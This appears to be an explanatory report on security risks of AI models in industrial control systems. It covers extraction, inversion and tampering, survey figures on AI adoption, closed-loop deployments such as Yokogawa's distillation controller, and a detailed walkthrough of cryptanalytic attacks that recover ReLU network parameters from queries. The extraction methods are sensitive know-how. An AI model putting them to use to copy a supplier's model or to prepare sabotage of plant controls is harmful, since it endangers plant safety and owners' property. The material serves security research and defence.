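# AI models in industrial control: security risks and how far a deployed model can be copied or reverse-engineered

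## How AI models are used in industrial control and how they can be attacked

Industrial control is the automatic regulation of physical processes such as drying, refining, water treatment and power generation. Traditionally, engineers write the control rules by hand. Factories and utilities now also use AI models, which have learned from data how a process behaves, to predict faults, recommend adjustments or set temperatures, pressures and speeds. A plant may build its own model or buy one from an outside supplier. In October 2026, the US National Security Agency told owners of industrial control systems that organisations are increasingly adding AI to these systems and that this gives attackers new ways in, according to Executive Gov's *NSA Outlines Zero Trust Model for Operational Technology*.

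### The plant and its controls

Operational technology (OT) is the hardware and software that monitors or controls physical equipment and processes. Its basic unit is the control loop, which has three parts according to the *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). A sensor measures a physical property, such as temperature or flow, and sends the measurement to a controller. The controller uses the measurement and a target value, called the setpoint, to calculate a command. An actuator, such as a valve or a motor, carries out the command, and the sensor measures again. The controller is often a programmable logic controller (PLC), a rugged industrial computer.

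A supervisory system above the PLCs collects readings, displays them to operators and sends setpoints down to the controllers. Engineers call it a SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) system when it covers scattered equipment, such as a pipeline or a power grid, and a distributed control system when it runs a single site, such as a refinery. Control loops can also be nested, with one loop supplying the setpoint for another. An AI model is easy to add to this arrangement because it can supply a setpoint and leave the PLC to hold it.

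In a fictional example, a plant that dries a powdered food ingredient in hot air buys a small neural network. The network is a function built from layers of weighted sums, and the supplier has fitted its weights to data. Every ten seconds, it receives readings from twelve sensors (such as the moisture of the incoming powder and the humidity of the exhaust air) and outputs the dryer's temperature setpoint. A PLC adjusts the burner to hold that temperature. A safety instrumented system, separate from the network and the PLC, shuts the burner down if the dryer passes a fixed limit.

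If the network has one hidden layer of 32 units, it has 449 parameters: 12 × 32 weights and 32 biases in the hidden layer, and 32 weights and one bias in the output layer. At four bytes each, the parameters take up less than two kilobytes. The network produces 8,640 setpoints a day, or a little over three million a year.

Office computing puts the confidentiality and integrity of data first. In OT, according to NIST, safety comes before everything else, usually followed by integrity and availability, and then confidentiality. The priorities differ because a wrong command in OT can injure someone or wreck equipment. Restarting a computer, a routine fix in an office, may also be unacceptable in the middle of a continuous process, and operators often have to plan an outage days or weeks ahead.

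A stolen copy of the dryer model matters to the plant as well as the supplier, even though this ranking puts it below a wrong setpoint, which scorches a batch, and a missing one, which may stop the line. The powder goes on drying after the theft, but the copy can help somebody work out how to produce the wrong setpoint. OT components also commonly stay in service for 10 to 15 years, often with support from a single vendor, so a plant may still depend on the model long after the supplier has stopped wanting to maintain it.

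### Where the models sit

Engineers often use the Purdue model to sort a plant's devices and networks into levels, from the equipment up to the business offices. The table below lists one AI use per level, taken from *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote with other agencies from the US and six other countries.

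| Purdue level | What it contains | One AI use |
|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors and actuators | Readings serve as training data for predictive models |
| 1: local control | PLCs and similar controllers | A lightweight model inside the controller detects anomalies or balances loads |
| 2: local supervision | SCADA, distributed control systems, operator screens | A model picks up early signs of equipment trouble and alerts operators |
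| 3: site operations | Production management systems and historians (databases of past readings) | A model predicts when equipment will need maintenance |
| 4 and 5: business networks | Company IT | Language models and agents help improve business processes |

CISA and its partners list established and potential uses together, so the table does not show how common each use is. In most of the uses at the operational levels, the model monitors or advises. Only the uses at Level 1, where a model may also help keep equipment in a known safe state, come close to controlling the process. The dryer network spans two levels because it makes a supervisory decision and sends it to a Level 1 controller.

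The same guidance places predictive models mostly at Levels 0 to 3 and large language models mostly at Levels 4 and 5. The dryer network, a predictive model, has twelve inputs and one numerical output, and the same readings always produce the same setpoint, so anyone who can feed it readings can study it methodically. A language model is far larger and takes in and produces text. Its developers usually build in randomness, so the same prompt can yield different answers. We can therefore learn little about one kind of model from an experiment that copies the other kind alone.

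Agents, programs that use AI models to choose and carry out actions, raise the further problem of what the program has permission to do. The intelligence and cybersecurity agencies of the US, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK issued separate joint guidance on agents in spring 2026. *US, Allies Issue Joint Guidance on Agentic AI System Security* (Edwards, 2026) reported that the agencies named excessive privileges, unwanted behaviour and unclear accountability among the risks, as well as those that agents inherit from language models.

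<br>

Each of these uses can be either advisory or closed-loop. In advisory use, the model makes a recommendation and a person decides. In closed-loop use, the model's output goes to the controls without a person approving each change. (Control engineers use "closed loop" more broadly, for any arrangement with feedback, including the PLC holding the dryer's temperature.) CISA and its partners draw a similar line between passive and active AI, and warn that problems with an active system can escalate before operators notice.

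How fast a model works partly determines whether advisory or closed-loop use is realistic. An operator who had to approve the dryer's setpoints would face 360 decisions an hour and would probably soon approve them without looking, which would make the advisory use effectively closed-loop.

### Three ways to deliver a model

A supplier can run the model in its own cloud, install it on the plant's server, or build it into a device. Where the model runs largely determines who can access which parts of the system.

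With a cloud service, the plant sends twelve readings over a network and receives a setpoint. The plant can only query the model, which means giving it inputs and observing its outputs, and never sees the parameters. The supplier sees every reading, which reveals a good deal about how the plant runs, and can change the model or switch it off remotely. An intruder with the plant's login can send their own queries, and one who controls the connection may be able to alter the setpoint before it reaches the plant. An intruder who breaks into the supplier's systems can reach the model itself and possibly every other customer's data.

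When the software runs on the plant's own server, the model is a file on the plant's disk. Staff can query it as often as they like without the supplier counting the queries, and they can copy it unless the supplier has encrypted the file or tied it to particular hardware. The supplier can't see the daily readings unless it keeps a remote connection for maintenance. An intruder who reaches the server can also copy the file or replace it.

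A model inside a device, such as a PLC or a smart sensor, is harder to classify. The plant owns the device but may be unable to read its memory. The supplier can change the model through software updates, and CISA and its partners note that some devices with built-in AI may need an internet connection to function, so the plant may still depend partly on a cloud. Someone who physically has the device can also use side channels, which are by-products of computing, such as power use or radio emissions, that reveal what a chip is calculating. An attacker might not need the plant's own device if the supplier sells the same model in the same hardware to anyone.

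NIST (2025), in a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, sorts attackers by what they know. A black-box attacker has little or no knowledge of the system and may only be able to send queries. A white-box attacker knows everything, including the training data. A gray-box attacker knows part of the system, such as the parameters but not the training data. By these definitions, a cloud customer has black-box access. A plant operator who can open the model file on the plant's server has gray-box access, or white-box access if the operator also supplied the training data. Someone with a device that runs the model starts with black-box access and may gain gray-box access with the right measuring equipment.

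### Extraction, inversion and tampering

Model extraction means obtaining an exact or approximate copy of a model without the owner's permission. An attacker can copy the model file from a server, read the parameters through a side channel, or query the model. Most research concerns querying, in which the attacker sends many inputs, records the outputs and builds a copy from the input-output pairs. The survey *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) points out that the attacker can analyse the copy offline, where the original's access controls and usage limits do not apply.

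Model inversion means inferring facts about a model's training data from its outputs or parameters. Researchers often use the term more narrowly, for attacks that reconstruct typical examples of the data. NIST has separate names for several related attacks, including membership inference, which determines whether a particular record was in the training set, and property inference, which determines something about the set as a whole. If the dryer's supplier trained its network on records from several customers, one customer might try to learn what share of those records came from runs at an unusually high temperature, and so guess at a rival's recipe. Most process readings are out of date within minutes, but CISA and its partners warn that a model trained on them may retain them in statistical form for much longer.

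Tampering means changing a model's behaviour through its training data, its stored file, its memory or its inputs. In data poisoning, an attacker could plant false moisture readings in the dryer's records before the supplier next retrains the network. An attacker could also swap the model's file, or flip bits in the memory of the machine that runs it. Faking the signal from a humidity sensor is an attack on a finished model's inputs, which NIST calls evasion. It leaves the network intact, so checking the model's file would not reveal the attack.

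None of these definitions covers a supplier's withdrawal. A supplier that goes bankrupt or ends a contract isn't carrying out an attack, but the dryer loses its setpoints just as it would if an intruder had cut the connection.

### Exact and approximate copies

How good a copy has to be depends on its purpose. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) sets out a scale that later work still uses. The highest level is a copy with the same architecture and exactly the same parameters. The paper shows that for many networks, including the common type assumed for the dryer, nobody can obtain such a copy from inputs and outputs alone.

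The outputs can at best identify a family of networks that behave identically. Each hidden unit computes z, the weighted sum of its inputs plus a bias, and passes on max(0, z). Multiplying the unit's incoming weights and bias by any positive number c, and dividing its outgoing weight by c, leaves its contribution unchanged because (1/c) × max(0, c × z) equals max(0, z). The setpoint therefore stays the same for all possible readings. Reordering the 32 units along with their weights also leaves the setpoint unchanged, and there are about 2.6 × 10³⁵ possible orders.

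Any member of that family will do for practical purposes. Exact recovery therefore means recovering either the original parameters or a network that gives the same output for every input, which Jagielski and colleagues call functionally equivalent. NIST uses that phrase more loosely, for a model that performs similarly on the task, so readers need to check which definition is behind a claim of "functionally equivalent" extraction.

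An approximate copy is a separately trained model that behaves much like the original on the inputs that matter. It can be scored on accuracy, which is how often it gets the right answer, or on fidelity, which is how often or how closely it matches the original, including its mistakes. If the original runs a dryer two degrees too hot on humid mornings, a high-fidelity copy does the same, while a copy built for accuracy should avoid the error.

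Formally, fidelity is the probability that the copy and the original agree on an input drawn from a chosen distribution. Jagielski and colleagues count two models as agreeing when they pick the same category, but the dryer network outputs a temperature, so measuring its fidelity requires choosing a tolerance, perhaps half a degree. The choice of distribution matters at least as much, because a copy may match the original through months of ordinary production and be badly wrong during a cold start or after a sensor fails.

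A competitor who wants a cheap dryer controller needs accuracy but does not need to reproduce the supplier's mistakes. The company running the plant may also want a copy, in case the supplier raises the price or withdraws the product. It needs fidelity across the plant's normal operating range, because its staff have adjusted the rest of the line to the way the supplier's network behaves. It also has the easiest access, since if it keeps its records, it gains three million pairs of inputs and outputs a year without sending any extra queries. Its contract and the law determine whether it may use them to make a copy.

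An intruder preparing sabotage needs a copy that matches the original on the unusual inputs that cause errors, which matter least to the other two. Jagielski and colleagues explain that misleading inputs that work on a faithful copy are more likely to work on the original, and the intruder can search for them without touching the plant. There is some evidence that intruders do prepare in this way. In August 2026, US agencies warned of attackers who had built tools to read and write the memory, settings and program logic of Siemens PLCs. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *ICS Operators Warned of AI-Driven Attacks on Siemens PLCs*, the agencies believed that the attackers were using their read access to understand target sites so they could disrupt them later. This supports the motive, although the purpose is the agencies' inference. The programs were ordinary control logic, so the warning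 doesn't show whether anyone has extracted an AI model from a plant.

It also suggests that an attacker doesn't always need a copy of the model. An intruder who can already write setpoints to the dryer's PLC can ruin a batch without knowing anything about the model. A copy becomes useful when the intruder can reach only the sensors, or wants the temperature to drift slowly enough that nobody notices.

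## Surveys and deployment records: how far plants rely on outside models

The harm these attacks could do depends on how many plants use AI models and how much control they give them. The most direct figures come from a 2026 survey by the SANS Institute, a cybersecurity training and research organisation. Help Net Security's *AI has ended the assumption that an obscure OT device is a safe one* reports that 37% of organisations had deployed AI for OT automation, production optimisation or process control, or were piloting it. Of the operational AI deployments, 26% could write data or commands back to control systems, most of them through a cloud connection. Respondents were unsure whether another 26% could.

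### What the surveys can show

A system that can write to the controls may only write a forecast for operators to read, or may need a person to approve each command. The share of systems in closed-loop use could therefore be much smaller than the 26% with write access. If the 26% applies to everyone in the 37%, about 10% of all the organisations have AI with write access (0.37 × 0.26 ≈ 0.10). That share would rise to about 19% if every system in the "unsure" group also had it. Both estimates are rough because it is unclear from the article whether pilots count as operational deployments.

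The number of unsure respondents is striking, since this is a basic fact about a control system. SANS's explanation is that such a system typically involves an AI platform, a cloud host and an automation vendor, and no single party documents whether the combination can send commands to the controls. At the dryer, the AI supplier might know only that its network outputs a number, and the PLC's manufacturer only that the PLC accepts values from a certain server. Takepoint Research found a similar gap in a survey about AI for OT security. Only 11.9% of its respondents had formally reviewed which AI decisions could directly affect physical equipment, safety systems or the plant's ability to keep running, according to Nozomi Networks' *Less than 8% of OT and ICS Companies Have Robust AI Deployment* (2026). Nozomi sells OT security products and helped pay for the survey.

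Help Net Security does not say how many people answered the SANS survey on AI or how the questions were worded. SANS's general OT security survey of the same year had 696 respondents, according to Help Net Security's *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack* (2026). If the AI survey was equally large, about 258 respondents had AI in operation or on trial, and about 67 of them reported write access. The 26% would then have a margin of error of about five percentage points, even if the sample was random. A larger sample would narrow that margin but would not correct for bias from people choosing whether to answer. Respondents may work at unusually careful plants, or may have answered because they have an AI system that worries them, so the bias could raise or lower the figure.

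Security companies also have a commercial interest in alarming results. SANS's webcast announcement, *AI Threats to OT and ICS Security* (2026), acknowledges a sponsor and lists a product marketing director from the security company OPSWAT as co-presenter. Any resulting bias is probably a bigger problem for questions about threats than for a question about whether a plant uses AI.

Other surveys give very different adoption figures. Cisco, a network equipment maker, surveyed more than 1,000 decision-makers in 19 countries and found that 61% were deploying AI at scale, according to Help Net Security's *Cybersecurity is now the price of admission for industrial AI* (2026). Palo Alto Networks, a security company, surveyed more than 1,600 security and operations leaders and found that only 19% used AI across four or more operational areas, according to Help Net Security's *Even with OT network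 visibility, critical infrastructure operators struggle with legacy equipment* (2026).

These companies measured different things. Cisco included transport firms and uses such as quality inspection, where a camera can reject a faulty product without changing any setpoint. Palo Alto Networks' threshold of four areas excludes a plant with a single AI controller, no matter how much the plant depends on it. The dryer's owner would count toward SANS's 37% but not Palo Alto Networks' 19%.

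None of these percentages separates models that plants bought from models they built. SANS's finding about cloud connections suggests that outside companies are often involved, although a plant can also run its own model in a rented cloud. Food Engineering's *Control AI Access in the OT Environment* reports that suppliers are also building AI into control software. A marketing manager at Mitsubishi Electric Iconics Digital Solutions told the magazine that the company was prototyping machine learning for fault detection in its supervisory software. He expected the earliest benefits to come from AI that helps engineers configure systems, because the company's automation systems are largely disconnected from the internet. A plant could therefore acquire a supplier's model through a software upgrade without deciding to buy one, and its staff might not think to mention it in a survey.

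### Closed-loop deployments on record

Company statements show more clearly what closed-loop use involves. In one well-documented case, ENEOS Materials uses a distillation column in Yokkaichi, Japan, to produce butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber. The column separates substances with similar boiling points, and product quality suffers if the liquid level fluctuates. According to Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, operators worked two key valves by hand because the plant's automatic controls could not adjust them well enough as the weather changed.

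Yokogawa, a Japanese automation company, supplied a controller that uses reinforcement learning, in which a program tries different actions and gradually comes to favour those whose results score well. The program trained on a simulated plant. It then served as an advisory system, recommending valve settings that operators entered into the control system themselves. The companies let it move the valves directly only after this advisory stage.

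The first closed-loop run lasted 35 days, from 17 January to 21 February 2022. A new version took over in April, after a maintenance shutdown, and the companies agreed to adopt it formally in March 2023, after almost a year of testing. Yokogawa (2023) and ENEOS Materials claim that the controller used 40% less steam than manual control and cut carbon dioxide emissions by the same percentage. The baseline is only the steam previously used to maintain the liquid level, so the percentage saving for the whole plant must be smaller. The comparison is also with manual control, on a process that conventional automation had failed to control, so we can infer little from it about what the AI would save where an ordinary controller already works well.

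Staff at Yokkaichi can stop the AI and go back to the plant's ordinary control system, and the plant also has safety instrumentation. During the 35-day run, operators phoned a manager several times to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of. They evidently didn't feel free to stop it without asking, and that delay would matter in a fast-moving fault.

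Yokogawa (2025) announced that it had put several AI control agents into service at Fadhili, a gas plant in Saudi Arabia owned by the oil company Aramco. It introduced them in three phases, until they controlled the core of the acid gas removal unit. According to Control Global's *Aramco and Yokogawa commission autonomous-control, AI agents*, initial results showed 10–15% lower steam and amine use (amine is the chemical that absorbs the gases) and about 5% lower power use, but the companies were still evaluating the project. The agents work through Yokogawa's own control system so that they can use the plant's existing safety functions. This is sensible, but it makes the plant depend on one company for both the AI and the control system.

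Google has used AI to control the cooling of its data centres. The project began in 2016 with a system that only made recommendations (Gamble and Gao, 2018, *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*). After Google moved to direct control, the improvement in cooling efficiency rose from 12% to around 30% over nine months (9to5Google, 2018). The system checked each action against the operators' list of safety limits, and operators could leave AI control at any time. Google also restricted how far the AI could adjust the cooling (DataCentreNews UK). Google developed the system with its sister company DeepMind, so the case is evidence about closed-loop control but not about dependence on an outside supplier.

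Companies that built or bought the systems reported all the claimed savings, and they have little reason to publicise a controller they switched off. The Yokkaichi and Google cases are good evidence that closed-loop AI can run for months within narrow limits, but we can't infer from them how many attempts fail.

### How reliance fails without an attacker

If the dryer's network runs in the supplier's cloud and the connection drops, the PLC may hold the last setpoint, switch to a fixed default or stop the dryer, depending on how engineers have programmed it. Holding the last setpoint causes the least disruption at first, but the powder may scorch if the next batch arrives drier. A service that works 99.9% of the time is down for almost nine hours a year, during which the dryer misses about 3,150 setpoints. Nobody would notice that downtime if it were spread across isolated ten-second gaps,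 but a single outage of that length would last longer than a normal shift.

A supplier can also cause trouble while the service is running normally, by changing the model without telling the plant. A new version might be more accurate on average across all customers but run the plant's dryer two degrees cooler, even though staff have adjusted the rest of the line to the old behaviour. The operator's screen would look the same. Michael Hoffman, who wrote the SANS report, recommends checking AI-generated setpoints against equipment limits, as control systems already do with operators' entries, but a two-degree change would probably pass that check. At Yokkaichi, by contrast, both companies worked on the new version, and staff say they can return to the current model if they are unhappy with the new one. A cloud customer can do that only if the supplier still offers the old version.

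An unchanged model can become unreliable when the process around it changes. Engineers call this drift, and CISA and its partners list it as a significant risk of AI in OT. For example, the dryer's burner may wear, or the plant may buy its ingredient from a different farm, so that the same readings no longer indicate the same conditions as in the training data. The evidence on drift from Yokkaichi is mixed. In its 2023 announcement, Yokogawa reported that the controller stayed stable through changes of about 40°C in outdoor temperature, and that the same model could still be used after the plant was modified during a maintenance shutdown. But in its other account, Yokogawa reported that a new version went into operation after the shutdown in early 2022. Both accounts can be true if the companies replaced the model to improve it, not because it had stopped working. Even so, the case is weak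 evidence that a plant could leave a model unchanged for years.

Suppliers also retire old versions, and they may suspend a service over an unpaid bill, a legal order or a security problem. They usually set a date for retirement, and a contract can require notice, but a suspension may take effect immediately and stop a cloud model at once. A model file on the plant's own server may keep working for years unless it needs to check its licence online, but the plant will not have the supplier's help when the process drifts. General-purpose language models can also refuse an individual request that their developer's rules class as dangerous, even when the service is available. The dryer network does not refuse requests because it calculates a temperature from whatever readings it receives.

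In SANS's general survey, 10% of respondents said they could operate indefinitely if their main automation vendor disappeared tomorrow, and 58% said they would be down within a year. Only 20% had a fully functional programme for managing risks from outside companies, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OT Incidents Hit a Third of Industrial Organizations, SANS Finds*. The question about losing a vendor was hypothetical and concerned automation vendors in general. Losing only an AI supplier could be less serious, because the PLCs would still work. It could also disrupt production sooner, because a cloud model can become unavailable in the middle of a batch, while installed equipment keeps running until it needs a repair or a replacement part.

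<br>

In many of these cases, the plant's last resort is to have people do the model's job, and their ability to do it can fade. At Yokkaichi, "normal" operation without the AI means that operators adjust the two valves by hand, as they did before 2022, but they now get much less practice. When a manager at ENEOS Materials welcomed the technology, he named the retirement of experienced staff as one of the industry's severe challenges. The AI is therefore partly replacing the same skills that the plant would need if the AI failed. Staff also say that they gain new know-how by watching the AI work, which may make them better operators but is a poor substitute for handling the valves themselves during a disturbance.

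The general survey suggests that many plants don't know how well they would manage without central control. Only 15% of practitioners said their critical processes could sustain safe production in manual mode for more than 48 hours, while 34% said they were partially capable and 40% did not know. SANS (2026) and the survey's sponsor, the security company Claroty, list the 40% figure among the main findings. Staff turnover adds to the risk, since 68% said that losing one or two veteran employees would delay incident response or create severe operational risk.

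Security chiefs were far more confident. All who answered expected their plants to keep running if attackers compromised the company's entire IT network, 38% of them indefinitely on isolated control systems and 62% temporarily on manual controls. The sample was smaller and the question different, and "temporarily" could mean less than 48 hours, so the two sets of answers don't strictly conflict. But few chiefs had tested their assumption thoroughly, and only 14% reported routine technical testing. Their organisations also held tabletop exercises, in which a team talks through an imagined incident. IT security staff were required to attend 83% of these, but plant managers and the frontline engineers and operators who would have to run equipment by hand were required at only 58%.

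## Mathematical results: recovering a model's exact parameters from its answers

An attacker who cannot copy a model's file may still be able to query the model. Cryptographers have shown that, for one common type of neural network, the answers to well-chosen queries can reveal the parameters almost exactly. Their methods need conditions that an attacker may not have in a plant, and researchers disagree about how well the methods work on deep networks.

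### How kinks give the parameters away

The dryer's network is a ReLU (short for "rectified linear unit") network. Each hidden unit computes z, its weighted sum plus bias, and outputs max(0, z), also written ReLU(z). The unit's graph is two straight lines that meet in a kink where z is zero. Adding such units together, or feeding them into another layer, only produces more straight pieces, so the whole network is piecewise linear, meaning its output changes at a constant rate until some unit switches on or off.

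Take a network with one input and two hidden units:

f(x) = 2 ReLU(x − 1) − 3 ReLU(x − 4)

Below x = 1, both units output zero and the slope is 0. Between 1 and 4, only the unit with threshold 1 is active, so f(x) = 2x − 2 and the slope is 2. Above 4, both are active, so f(x) = 10 − x and the slope is −1. The kinks are at the thresholds, 1 and 4, where the slope changes by 2 and −3, the units' output weights.

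An attacker who doesn't know the formula can recover it from the model's answers. Queries at 2 and 3 return 2 and 4, which fit the line 2x − 2. Queries at 5 and 6 return 5 and 4, which fit the line 10 − x. The lines meet at x = 4, where both equal 6. If a query at 4 also returns 6, there is probably just one kink between 3 and 5. Any other answer means there is more than one, so the attacker searches smaller intervals.

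With twelve inputs, as in the dryer network, a unit's kink is a flat surface containing every combination of readings for which its z is exactly zero. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption*, set out a formula for measuring a kink, which they take from a 2020 paper by Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov. The attacker queries a point on the kink and the points a small step ε to either side:

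[f(x + ε) + f(x − ε) − 2f(x)] / ε

The result is zero on a straight piece. In the example, a step of 0.1 gives (0.2 + 0 − 0)/0.1 = 2 at x = 1, and (5.9 + 5.8 − 12)/0.1 = −3 at x = 4.

The same measurement works along any direction in a larger input space. Suppose one of the dryer's units has a weight of 3 on moisture, −2 on humidity and 1 on its output. Nudging the moisture reading gives 3 and nudging the humidity reading gives 2. Nudging both together gives 1, not 5, so the two weights have opposite signs. The attacker can repeat this for the other ten readings to learn how all the unit's weights relate to one another.

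### What the kinks leave open

The attacker still doesn't know each unit's scale, but doesn't need it to reproduce the model's outputs, because a unit can be rescaled without changing them. For example, 2 ReLU(x − 1) equals ReLU(2x − 2) for every x.

A more serious gap is that the attacker still doesn't know which way each unit faces. ReLU(1 − x) has its kink at x = 1, just like ReLU(x − 1), but it is active below 1 instead of above it. The slope of 2 ReLU(1 − x) also rises by 2 at the kink, from −2 to 0. In the dryer example, the attacker can't tell from the kink whether the weights are 3 and −2 or −3 and 2, because the formula gives only the absolute value of their combined effect. Confusing 2 ReLU(x − 1) with 2 ReLU(1 − x) gives the wrong output everywhere except at the kink, because the two differ by 2x − 2.

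For the two-unit network, the slope at the far left shows which side of its kink each unit is active on. The four possible combinations of directions would give slopes of 0, −2, 3 and 1 there, and the observed slope is 0, so both units must be active to the right of their kinks. But every extra unit doubles the number of combinations. A computer can search the roughly 4.3 billion combinations for 32 units, but no computer can search the roughly 10⁷⁷ for 256 units. Attacks therefore work in two stages. Signature recovery finds each unit's weights up to an unknown multiplier, and sign recovery finds which side of the kink is active.

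### From numerical answers to labels

According to *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2024), Jagielski and colleagues made the first exact-recovery attack on ReLU networks, which worked for a single hidden layer. Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov then treated the problem as codebreaking, with the parameters as the secret key. Their 2020 attack recovers one layer at a time. Once attackers know a layer, they can calculate its output and treat the next layer as if it were the first. The largest network Carlini and colleagues attacked had 128 hidden units and about 100,000 parameters.

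Their signature recovery runs in polynomial time, meaning the work grows no faster than a fixed power of the network's size. If it grows with the cube of the number of units, for example, doubling the units multiplies the work by eight. For most networks, however, their sign recovery takes exponential time, which can double with every added unit. Canales-Martínez and colleagues found a polynomial-time method for recovering signs in 2024.

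All these attacks need the network's raw numerical outputs. A classifier that returns only a hard label, such as "dog" or "car", gives the same answer on both sides of most kinks, and several of these researchers had described hard labels as a defence. Chen and colleagues showed in 2024 that the defence could fail, but they estimate that their attack takes about n × 2^(n² + n + k) steps for n units in k hidden layers. Four units in two layers would take about 17 million steps, while 32 units in a single layer would take about 2¹⁰⁶².

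Chen and colleagues attacked networks with up to 100,000 parameters in a few hours. This was possible because nearly all of those parameters were weights on the inputs. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues, 2024) reports that the networks had at most four hidden units. A parameter count is thus a poor guide to how hard a network is to recover. The two groups disagree about how many queries Chen and colleagues' attack needs. Carlini and colleagues call the number polynomial, but Chen and colleagues estimate that it doubles with each additional unit.

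At the Eurocrypt conference in 2025, Carlini and colleagues presented a more efficient way to use labels. The attacker takes two inputs with different labels and repeatedly halves the distance between them to find a point on the boundary between the two categories. The attacker then moves along this boundary, which is flat until it crosses a unit's kink, where it usually bends. The tilt of the boundary on both sides of one bend only narrows down the unit's weights, but two suitable bends from the same first-layer unit determine its signature. To find the sign, the attacker moves away from a bend in both directions and compares the distances to the next bend caused by a deeper layer. The distance tends to be shorter on the side where the unit is active.

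Carlini and colleagues reported using this method to recover all 935,370 parameters of an image classifier with 832 hidden units in four layers. They estimated that the previous hard-label attack would have needed 2²⁵⁶ steps. However, their program read some of the network's internal values, which a real attacker could not see.

### The dispute over polynomial time

*Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (Ito, Miura and Todo, October 2025) also challenged the theory. The attack has to find bends for every unit, so it assumes that every unit switches on and off reasonably often. If an attacker of the two-unit network could only use inputs between 2 and 3, the unit with threshold 1 would always be active, and the function would be a straight line with no bend to find. In a deep network, a unit can stay active even when the attacker may choose any input, because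 the earlier layers restrict what reaches the later ones.

An attacker can leave out a unit that is never active, because it always contributes zero. But a unit that is always active affects the output, so an attacker who leaves it out will miscalculate the layers after it.

Ito and colleagues trained 20-layer networks, with 256 units in each hidden layer, to recognise handwritten digits and items of clothing. They measured how often the least frequently switching units in each layer switched, and found that this rate fell exponentially with depth. Among the million bends they collected, each unit's share was roughly proportional to 2p(1 − p), where p is the fraction of inputs for which the unit is active. This value is 0.5 for a unit active half the time and about 0.000002 for one inactive on one input in a million, so an attacker would need about 250,000 times as many bends to find the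 second unit.

More data did not make up for a missing unit. When the researchers left one always-active unit out of the ninth layer, using more bends reduced the error in the tenth layer's weights at first, but the error then levelled off.

They also proposed a repair called cross-layer extraction. An always-active unit behaves like a straight line, so the attacker can recover its contribution from kinks in the next layer and build the copy without a ReLU at that point. The copy then matches the original as long as the unit stays active. If the attacker treats 20 units as permanently on or off, and each departs from that state on at most one input in a million, the copy will be wrong on at most 20 inputs in a million. Ito and colleagues tested the repair on layers with 1, 2 and 13 always-active units and recovered their combined contribution almost perfectly.

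The objection is convincing for networks of this depth, but it doesn't show that a network with four hidden layers can't be recovered. The repair also gives the attacker a copy that fails on rare inputs, which is not strictly an exact recovery. Both the original attack and the repair assume that the attacker can measure bends without error. Ito and colleagues therefore call them "entirely theoretical" and leave open whether they would work despite ordinary rounding errors in deep networks.

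### What attackers can do with answers alone

Three papers from August to October 2026 tested parts of the method: *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (Chen, Tang and colleagues; the lead author is Zirui Chen, not the Yi Chen of the 2024 paper), *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (Ito, Miura and Todo), and *Extraction meets Distillation* (Biswas, Ojha and colleagues). The table compares their runs with the 832-unit result. "None" in the last column means the run was fully black-box.

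| Paper | Network | Reported result | Help from inside the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and colleagues, 2024 | 832 units in 4 hidden layers | All 935,370 parameters | Gradients (local slopes) and unit states |
| Chen and colleagues, 2026 | 256 units in 4 hidden layers | Signatures of the first two layers and of 26 of the 64 units in the third | None |
| Chen and colleagues, 2026 | The same 832-unit design | Signatures of the first layer and of 238 of the 256 units in the second | Gradients, to find the bends |
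| Ito and colleagues, 2026 | 64 or 96 units in 4 or 6 hidden layers | All layers, except units that are never or almost never active; over 98% label agreement | None |
| Biswas and colleagues, 2026 | Two image classifiers | 56.40% and 58.29% label agreement | Gradients, unit outputs and true parameters |

The 2026 run by Ito and colleagues is the best evidence that the whole attack can work on a trained network. They describe it as the first fully black-box demonstration of its kind, although Carlini and colleagues had included a black-box run in their own paper, on an artificial network whose weights did not come from training. The networks Ito and colleagues copied were small, with about 14,000 parameters, roughly one sixty-sixth as many as the 832-unit network. They measured the 98% agreement on random noise, so it doesn't show how often the copies would agree with the originals on real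 images.

Part of their success came from a new way of finding signs, which reuses the bends the attacker has already collected. In a separate test with 50 bends per unit, the new method got 506 of 510 signs right, compared with 337 for the older method of walking along the boundary. That test used exact values for the earlier layers, which a real attacker would have to estimate.

The run only partly addresses the 2025 objection, because Ito and colleagues found no always-active units in these networks and so could not test the repair. They did use the same technique for a related problem, in which a weight stays hidden because the unit before it is never active at the relevant kink.

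Chen and colleagues worked on reducing the time needed to sort bends by unit. Carlini and colleagues had not compared every pair of bends, saying that a simple version would take weeks. Chen and colleagues estimated that the original method would need about 94 years to sort the first layer of the 832-unit network, while their own took a little over six hours. They extrapolated the 94 years from 200 bends, and Carlini and colleagues had noted that they could make their method faster. The six hours was measured, but finding the bends required access to the network's gradients.

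Even in the smaller black-box run, Chen and colleagues list about 1.8 billion queries for the second layer alone. At the dryer's normal rate of one setpoint every ten seconds, that many queries would take more than 570 years.

High agreement on a test set does not prove exact recovery, because a copy can learn to give the right labels with the wrong parameters. On two small synthetic networks, Biswas and colleagues made copies that agreed with the originals on 98.90% to 99.92% of new inputs. When they stopped their sign search from using the original's weights, it recovered the signs less accurately, but the final agreement remained high.

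For hard labels, the polynomial-time claim holds in theory if every unit switches often enough and the attacker can measure precisely. None of these papers reports recovering a large, deep, trained network from its labels alone.

### Would it work on the dryer?

The main attacks assume that the attacker can submit any input, that the network calculates with high precision and that its units are ReLUs. Most also assume that the attacker knows the number of layers and units. Shen and colleagues removed this last condition for networks that return raw numbers. Their attacker guesses a layer's width and raises the guess one unit at a time. If the guess is too high, the surplus weights in the next layer come out as zeros, which reveals the true width. A supplier therefore can't rely on a secret design to protect the dryer network.

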